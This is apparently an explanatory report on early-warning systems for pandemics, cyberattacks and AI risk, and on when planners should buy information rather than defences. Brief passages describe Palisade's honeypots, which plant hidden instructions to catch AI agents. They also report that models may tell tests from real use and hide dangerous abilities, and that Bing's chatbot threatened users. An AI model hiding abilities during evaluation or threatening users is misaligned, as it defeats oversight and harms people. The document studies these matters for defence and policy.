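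When a disease spreads faster, each extra day of warning is more valuable, but early detection probably gains fewer days. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, simulated three ways to find a new virus in a setting modelled on a deployed military force. For a virus like the original COVID-19 strain, environmental sampling detected it soonest, followed by wearable sensors and then by testing people with symptoms. Sampling and sensors lost much of their advantage when the disease spread quickly or caused symptoms in most infected people, because patients would soon reveal the outbreak anyway.

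### From a sewage sample to a public-health response

Metagenomic sequencing means reading all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one pathogen. CASPER, an American coalition of university laboratories and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sequences sewage this way.

Wastewater monitoring programmes typically sample each treatment plant once a week. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected over two years from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of Americans. The UK Health Security Agency's network, PRISM, is larger and covers about 25 million people in England (UKHSA, *Sewage detectives*, 2026). PRISM could grow cheaply because the agency already sampled sewage for polio, and its next phase has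 £3 million of new funding.

Scientists extract the genetic material and read about a billion short fragments from each sample. PCR, the more common method, finds only the sequence it was designed for, which SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares to searching a document for one word.

Software then compares the fragments with the genomes of known pathogens and raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes a second check, which looks for fragments with signs of genetic engineering and reconstructs the sequence around them. As CASPER grew, this check risked flagging more fragments than people could review. SecureBio gave the clear-cut cases to AI models, which cut the human workload by about 80% (SecureBio, 2026).

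Someone also has to confirm that an alert comes from infected people. In summer 2026, the company Biobot and researchers at Baylor College of Medicine monitored sewage from about 14 million people around World Cup venues and large cities. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes a rubella signal that persisted at one site. The level stayed flat, which is unusual for a spreading infection, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. The most likely source was a facility in the area that makes rubella products, but the team could not confirm the source because it had no validated PCR test for rubella in sewage.

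The last step is the response. Biobot told health departments about worrying results in less than 12 hours on average, but the departments then asked what a positive result at a low concentration meant and how to explain it to the public. Matus and Harrison concluded that response needs more investment than sequencing does.

### How small an outbreak can sequencing find?

Sewage sequencing can detect a single infection in an area of over a million people. In *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) traced 43 fragments out of more than 900 million to one sick child near Chicago. But the data arrived 19 days after sampling, and an outbreak that doubled every four days would have grown 27-fold in that time. The health department already knew about the child, so the finding did not change its response.

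By March 2026, CASPER's fastest time from sampling to notifying a health department had fallen to seven days, long enough for such an outbreak to grow 3.4-fold. SecureBio thinks heavy investment could eventually cut this to three days, which would halve the number of infections at the time of the alarm. CASPER had also detected measles 21 more times, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many cases it missed.

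The cost of early detection varies greatly. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) uses data from earlier studies to estimate the yearly cost, per site, of finding a virus like the one that causes COVID-19.

| Source of the data | All genetic material, 1% of people infected so far | All genetic material, 0.01% infected | Enriched for known viruses, 0.01% infected |
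|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Southern California | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Ohio | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | Not estimated |

Catching the virus at 0.01% instead of 1% would bring the alarm forward by about 27 days at a four-day doubling time. This earlier warning would cost between $1.8 million and $7.6 million a year at each site, based on the Californian figures, though sequencing has become cheaper since the studies' samples were taken. The differences between studies probably come from the sewers and the laboratory methods, so a planner should run a pilot before relying on any of these figures.

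Kaufman, who co-leads SecureBio's detection work, has estimated that about $10 million a year would pay for a system that finds a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it. In the United States, up to 340,000 people could still be infected by then, about ten weeks after the first infection if infections double every four days. Doctors would probably notice a severe disease with unusual symptoms sooner. The system would be much more valuable against a virus that spreads for months before people become ill, because there might be no other warning.

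IFP proposes a more sensitive American detection system for up to $100 million a year. Of this, $44 million would pay for nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, which should reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Testing aircraft sewage at six airports would cost another $10 million and should reveal the virus before 0.04% had caught it. Both percentages come from simulations and apply to travellers, who may catch a foreign virus earlier than the rest of the population.

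Sewage data can be useful even in years without a new virus. UKHSA uses PRISM to track the strains of norovirus that put pressure on hospitals each winter. During a measles outbreak in South Carolina in 2025–2026, monitoring helped officials judge the spread and allocate resources, according to APHL, the association of American public health laboratories. APHL also describes signs of measles in stored samples from Oregon, dating from ten weeks before doctors found the first case of a 2024 outbreak. Nobody tested those samples in time to protect anyone in that outbreak, but the results improved later planning.

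### Threats that nobody listed in advance

Two measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026 show why the choice of test matters. Pray, Roguet and colleagues (2026), in *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*, report that a widely used PCR test found one patient's virus in sewage from about 30,000 people. The result came slightly before the state learned of the case that same day. The test missed the other patient's virus in all eight samples from the local treatment plant.

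A mutation had changed the short sequence that the PCR test looked for. Fewer than 2% of the available sequences of that measles type had the mutation before the test came out, compared with 75% afterwards. Sequencing all the viral material in the sewage did find the virus, and the test's developers released a corrected version on 2 March. However, officials already knew about the patient and went looking for the missing virus. The case is therefore good evidence that sequencing can find a variant that a targeted test misses, but weaker evidence that sequencing alone would have alerted officials.

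Untargeted sequencing can also pick up engineered viruses. CASPER found an engineered cytomegalovirus that came from harmless vaccine research near one of its sites. Like the rubella signal, this detection suggests that the method could find an engineered threat and that legitimate laboratories will trigger some alarms.

Some infections are much harder to find. Viruses that cause stomach illness reach sewage in large amounts, but influenza was so scarce in the untargeted data that Grimm and colleagues often did not find it. Enriching a sample for known viruses made COVID-19 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect in their example, but may make an unknown virus harder to find. A fragment unlike anything in the databases may also look as if it came from one of the many harmless organisms that nobody has catalogued.

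Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited deployment of an early-detection system, partly because it would measure real costs and detection rates. Such a pilot protects some people while providing evidence for deciding whether to expand.

### BioWatch

The American BioWatch programme did not show that it could either inform or defend. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in 2003, two years after letters containing anthrax killed five people. According to MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015), the programme had air collectors in 30 cities, including subways and airports. Technicians took the collectors' filters to laboratories, which tested them for selected biological agents.

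The doubling calculation does not apply to anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person, but the plan was reasonable in theory because antibiotics can protect people who take them before they fall ill. GAO, the watchdog agency of the US Congress, noted in 2012 that confirming a pathogen could take 12 to 36 hours. That would often have left time to hand out antibiotics.

The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that BioWatch had cost about $1 billion and that its automated replacement would cost another $3.1 billion in its first five years. The replacement was supposed to give results in under six hours, but its prototypes were neither durable nor sensitive enough. DHS cancelled the replacement in 2014.

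The existing system produced 149 mistaken detections from 2003 to 2014, about one a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Officials objected that these were not false positives, because the collectors had picked up real organisms, some of them probably harmless relatives of the germ that causes tularemia. That distinction does little to help a mayor decide whether to close a subway. After 149 false alarms and no attacks, the chance that the next alarm was real was probably below 2%, although mistaken detections became less frequent after 2013.

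Nobody knew whether BioWatch would work. This is a more serious criticism than the lack of a real attack, which does not prove that the system was a waste. BioWatch was meant to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but HSToday reported that after 12 years DHS still had no technical performance requirements to test it against. In 2015 GAO found that the department lacked reliable information about what the system could detect, so it could not make informed decisions about the costs and benefits of upgrading it. GAO recommended against upgrades until DHS had established what the system could detect, and the department generally agreed.

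Planners also learned little from BioWatch between attacks, since it tested only for selected agents and did not track ordinary disease. It cost $87 million in the year before the 2015 review, nearly as much as the whole system that IFP proposes. A sewage monitoring network with as many false alarms would still give planners data on winter viruses.

### Network logs and intrusion detection

Computer networks keep logs of who signed in and what each machine did. Intrusion-detection software searches these logs for known attack patterns or unusual behaviour, such as a receptionist's account copying thousands of patient files at night. The software stops harm only if a person or another program then blocks the account. Even if the alarm comes too late, the organisation can use the logs to learn how the attacker got in and what to repair.

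Many organisations are still slow to detect intrusions. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* reports that, in the attacks the firm investigated in 2024, intruders had typically been in the network for 11 days before anyone discovered them. In 57% of cases the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else, sometimes the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve the Zero Energy test network was 15.4 hours, so an attacker working at that speed could finish long before a typical victim noticed. Automatic blocking would help, but a hospital has to limit it to actions that would be tolerable if the alarm were false, such as making a user sign in again.

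Detection may work fairly well against the AI tools that criminals use now, which the National Cyber Security Centre described as noisy. Software can flag rapid retries regardless of which model the attacker is using. A patient attacker with a stolen password is harder to catch because their activity can look like an employee's.

### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer, file or account that exists only to attract attackers. Staff have no reason to use it, so almost any activity there is suspicious, whatever method the attacker uses. Inside a company's network, a fake password can trigger an alarm when an intruder tries it and lead the security team to them. A decoy on the open internet gives its owner little direct protection, but it can show many defenders which attacks are becoming common. Some of the attack data used by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System comes from such decoys.

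Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, adapted public decoys to look for AI agents. Its paper *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025) describes hiding instructions in the text that an intruder sees. An AI agent may follow them, while an ordinary hacking program will not. The researchers also measured response times, because an agent can answer an unexpected question faster than a person can type. Over about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million.

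That was strong evidence that AI agents were still rare among attackers who scan the internet at random. It was much weaker evidence about attackers who choose their victims, since they may never touch a public decoy. An agent that ignores hidden instructions could also escape the count. The trial also took place well before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. A continuous count from the same decoys would be more useful to planners than one total, because it could reveal such a rise as it happened.

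### AI incident reporting

Incident reports describe harm or near misses involving an AI system, and can reveal problems that tests missed. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. Reporting doesn't require predicting the type of harm, but it does depend on someone noticing it, connecting it to AI and being willing to say so. For example, an organisation that never learns how criminals broke into its systems cannot report that they used a model.

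Public counts of AI incidents are rising but hard to interpret. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Its data come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. The total also mixes very different harms, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

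A report stops harm only if it quickly reaches someone who can act, as happened when Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign. A public database that lists an attack months later can help only against later attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends incident reporting and early-warning systems for dangerous AI capabilities, and urges policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time to change course.

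Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A report filed after 15 days can still help a regulator revise a rule, but it comes too late to help a hospital stop an attack that takes less than a day.

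## When is resolving the uncertainty the best investment?

A planner with one more unit of money could spend it on a laboratory trial, a forecast, a sewage-monitoring site or faster patching. Information is the best purchase when all of these conditions hold:

- The options are close in expected value, so that a plausible finding could change the choice.
- A wrong choice is costly and hard to reverse.
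- Researchers can answer the question before the planner has to decide.
- Someone will act on the answer.
- Broad hardening is expensive or weak, so that the planner can't simply buy it and stop worrying about which threat will come.

A good study can be worthless if just one condition fails. In the ministry's example, hardening averts 550 units of loss, and a report from analysts who are right 70% of the time raises the average loss averted to 601. The same report would be worth nothing if threat C were already 90% likely. Information is also worth less when choosing the wrong defence does less harm. If the wrong tailored defence averted 500 units instead of 100, even perfect information would be worth only 120 units, down from 250.

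### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

Suppose C has a probability of 0.7. The defence tailored to C is now the best option on average, averting 590 units, but the ministry could not recover the money spent on it. If the ministry could instead rent hardening for a quarter of the period while the analysts worked, and then choose, it would avert about 612 units, so renting first would be better than buying the tailored defence immediately.

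*Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In 1974 they showed that when a decision is irreversible and new information may arrive, keeping an option open has a value of its own, called the "quasi-option value". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later generalised the argument to investment. A company should demand more than a positive expected return before making a commitment it can't undo.

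Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. A worked exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a government that can cut carbon emissions now or wait to learn how strongly the climate responds to them. If waiting did no lasting damage, its value would equal the value of the information. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and if the lasting damage is large enough, the government should cut emissions before it learns this.

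Both effects can apply to the same threat. A government can't turn a stockpile of one vaccine into another, but the deaths that occur while it waits to buy are also irreversible. Its best response is often to start with the parts of a defence it could reuse.

### What waiting costs

The ministry's calculations have mostly assumed that the analysts report before any attack could happen. Suppose instead that their study takes a quarter of the period, that the attack is equally likely at any time, and that the ministry has no protection until it gets the report. The ministry then averts 0.75 × 601, or about 451 units. Hardening at once averts 550, so the ministry would do better without the study, even if the study were free.

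If the analysts are right 70% of the time, the ministry can justify going unprotected for at most about 8.5% of the period, or about a month in a year. The analysts would have to be right at least 90% of the time to justify going unprotected for a quarter of the period.

The result changes if the ministry hardens first and runs the study alongside. It averts 550 units of loss for the first quarter and an average of 601 for the rest, or about 588 overall. This assumes that moving the money from hardening to the tailored defence costs nothing, but the plan is still better than hardening alone if each switch costs less than about 71 units. A security contract that a hospital can cancel with a month's notice may therefore be worth more than a slightly cheaper one that ties it in for five years.

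Research should usually run alongside hardening for this reason. The exception is when the planner wouldn't have bought any protection in the meantime and so loses nothing by waiting.

### Facts that only a working defence reveals

A ministry has to put the defence in place, at least on a small scale at first, to learn how often a hospital's own alarms are false and whether its night staff respond to them. Studying attackers will not provide this information.

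Suppose a ministry has 50 hospitals and a protective measure that costs 4 units per hospital. The measure will prevent either 8 or 2 units of losses per hospital, with equal probability. If the ministry buys it everywhere at once, the expected net gain is 50 units. If the ministry first tries it in five hospitals and learns after a tenth of the period which figure is right, the expected gain rises to 77, because half the time it avoids wasting money on the other 45. If the pilot takes a quarter of the period, the expected gain falls to 50, the same as buying the measure everywhere at once.

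*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns companies adopting AI, makes a similar case for pilots. A pilot lets a company learn something about itself while leaving the larger decision open, whereas waiting only keeps the company flexible. The paper also cautions that an option has value only if there is a real decision to make later. A pilot therefore has no option value if ministers have already promised to expand it.

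*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses how fast a company should scale up a technology that may be dangerous, when some facts emerge only from use and others only with time. Deployment is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The paper proves that a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns gets the best worst-case result by capping the speed of expansion and revising the cap as evidence arrives. Planners can usually expand a defence faster than a technology like this, since the main risk is wasted money. But some facts still take time to learn, such as whether staff keep responding to alarms after two years of false ones.

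### Three decisions

The table applies the five conditions to three decisions.

| Condition | Basic cyber hygiene | Large defence against one biological threat | Threat with no defence yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options are close in value | No | Often | Depends on whether research could produce a defence |
| A mistake is costly and hard to reverse | No | Yes | Yes |
| The answer can come in time | Seldom | If the study starts early | Uncertain |
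| Someone will act on it | Varies | Only with money set aside | Researchers can act at once |
| Hardening is expensive or weak | No | Partly | Yes |

Suppose basic cyber hygiene, such as multi-factor authentication and tested backups, costs a hospital group £2,000 a month and prevents average losses of £20,000 a month. Delaying these measures for three months to study the threat would cost the group a net £54,000. If the study found no threat at all, the group could save £2,000 a month for the remaining 57 months of a five-year plan, or £114,000. The chance of that finding would have to be about 47% to make up for the delay, which is hardly plausible for hospitals in 2026.

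Information about the group's own systems is a much better investment. An audit that finds exposed passwords changes what staff fix first, and they can keep installing the basic measures during the audit.

**A large defence against one biological threat.** The cost of waiting depends on what the planner would otherwise do, as two outbreak programmes from the earlier calculation show. Before Active Site's laboratory trial, the $1 billion programme was worth buying because it would have averted an expected loss of $1.5 billion in the year it covered. Waiting three months for the trial result, with the price unchanged, would have cost $375 million in lost protection, and the result did not improve the decision.

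The $2.5 billion programme was not worth buying even before the trial, so a government loses nothing by waiting for a repeat trial before buying it, although a late result would leave less time to build. The programme is also hard to resell, and a striking result could change the decision. This is therefore the clearest case for spending the next dollar on information. The argument fails if cleaner air or another broad measure would give similar protection for less.

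If no defence against a threat exists yet, a better estimate of the threat's probability can only help a planner decide whether to look for one. Suppose a research programme costs £20 million and has a 25% chance of producing a defence that would avert £2 billion of losses if the threat arrived. The programme is worth funding if the threat's probability is above 4%, so a planner who starts at 10% would gain nothing from a forecast that moved the figure to 5% or 15%. Resolving the uncertainty about the defence would be more useful. An early experiment that revealed whether the programme would succeed would be worth £15 million, because three times out of four it would save the £20 million.

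Loss of human control over AI is an example, though unlike the attacks considered so far, it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) warned that dealing with this risk could require a lot of advance technical work, and that waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this problem for an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling too far behind a rival. In his scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, and it has only 30 months to finish all its work. The company can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

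One plan that does safety research first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe even if the research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, compared with 75% for development at full speed. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the company knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, it could keep both promises and customers would lose 4.1%. Evidence about the productivity of safety research could therefore be very valuable, but nobody has measured that productivity, and the scenario's numbers come from the judgements of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan also finds that a late pause can't make up for breaking the ceiling earlier.

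### Four positions on evidence and action

Researchers who disagree about AI policy often disagree about which of these conditions hold.

One group wants policy both to follow evidence and to generate it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends several kinds of policy that would produce evidence, because current evidence is limited. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They assume that a strict rule would be hard to undo and that researchers can answer the important questions in time. Supporters of this position still favour hardening software now, since security was inadequate before AI, and agreeing in advance how officials will respond to particular findings.

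*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds that demanding evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. AI companies also control much of the relevant information. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded, and a spacecraft with a one in ten chance of failure on each flight would complete nine flights 39% of the time.

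Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence may justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind at once. They list 15 goals for the second kind, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the European Union had at least partly met 14 of these goals and Britain had met one.

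Their argument depends on the third condition, because they expect the answer to come too late unless the law requires companies to help. They also assume that the rules impose little burden. This assumption is plausible for registration, where a threshold that catches the wrong company creates some unnecessary paperwork, but outside risk assessments cost more and can take up scarce evaluators' time.

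In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first and prefer "no regret" measures, which help whatever AI turns out to do. They also make reducing uncertainty a goal of policy. They want more research on how attackers actually use AI, and want governments to judge policies partly by how they affect the available evidence. For example, open-weight models help outside researchers study risks, while closed models are easier for their owners to monitor.

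Research can resolve some uncertainties but probably not others. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects choices that nobody has made yet. A planner should pay for more measurements in cases like the asteroid, but be much more sceptical of paying for them in cases like nuclear war. Whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory is more like the asteroid question because it can be tested, while whether a group will try to use the model depends more on future choices.

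Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy depends on the fifth condition failing, since it works only if hardening is affordable and effective. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that restricting access to models gains a few months at most. They would use that time to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that governments have been slow to invest in resilience, partly because it needs many agencies to cooperate, while a single agency can issue an order to a few AI companies. So the fourth condition, that someone will act, can fail for hardening as well as for information.

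In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test models are useful on any timeline, so they recommend putting these in place now. A strict safety rule for the next two years makes sense only if progress is fast, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it is slow. On this view, forecasts are mainly useful for helping officials adapt. Officials can use them to decide what to watch and when to revisit a policy that depends on timing, even if nobody can predict when advanced AI will arrive.

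They would also match each policy to its own kind of evidence. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, without waiting for people to use it widely. Support for workers can begin once jobs are actually lost, if governments have built the programmes beforehand.

This approach assumes that officials will keep reassessing and then change course. Sarma and colleagues are wary of tripwires that trigger a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to choose in advance. They also note that AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy. That record could equally support automatic triggers. If officials ignored earlier milestones when they were free to decide how to respond, better indicators may not lead them to act either.

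### Where the disagreement is factual

The most important factual dispute is how well hardening works. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn, which supports their argument. But by November, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so finding flaws first helps only defenders who can also fix them. There is much less evidence for biological defences, so a planner who accepts the case for resilience in cyber security could still want more research before relying on it in biology.

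Another dispute is whether companies will provide enough evidence voluntarily. Anthropic gave METR substantial access in 2026 but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This fits the warning from Casper and colleagues, but it is only one review of one company. Governments could test whether voluntary disclosure falls short by comparing what companies publish where the law requires reports with what they publish elsewhere.

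Timing matters to all four positions. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI matches people at most kinds of valuable work within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. Slow studies and slow forms of hardening, such as replacing old hospital systems, would then lose much of their value, while quick tests and repairs would become more valuable.

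Some of the disagreement would remain whatever the research found. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Someone who agrees with them may oppose a ban on open-weight models whether the estimated risk is 1% or 3%, and more research to refine the estimate would be worth little to that person.
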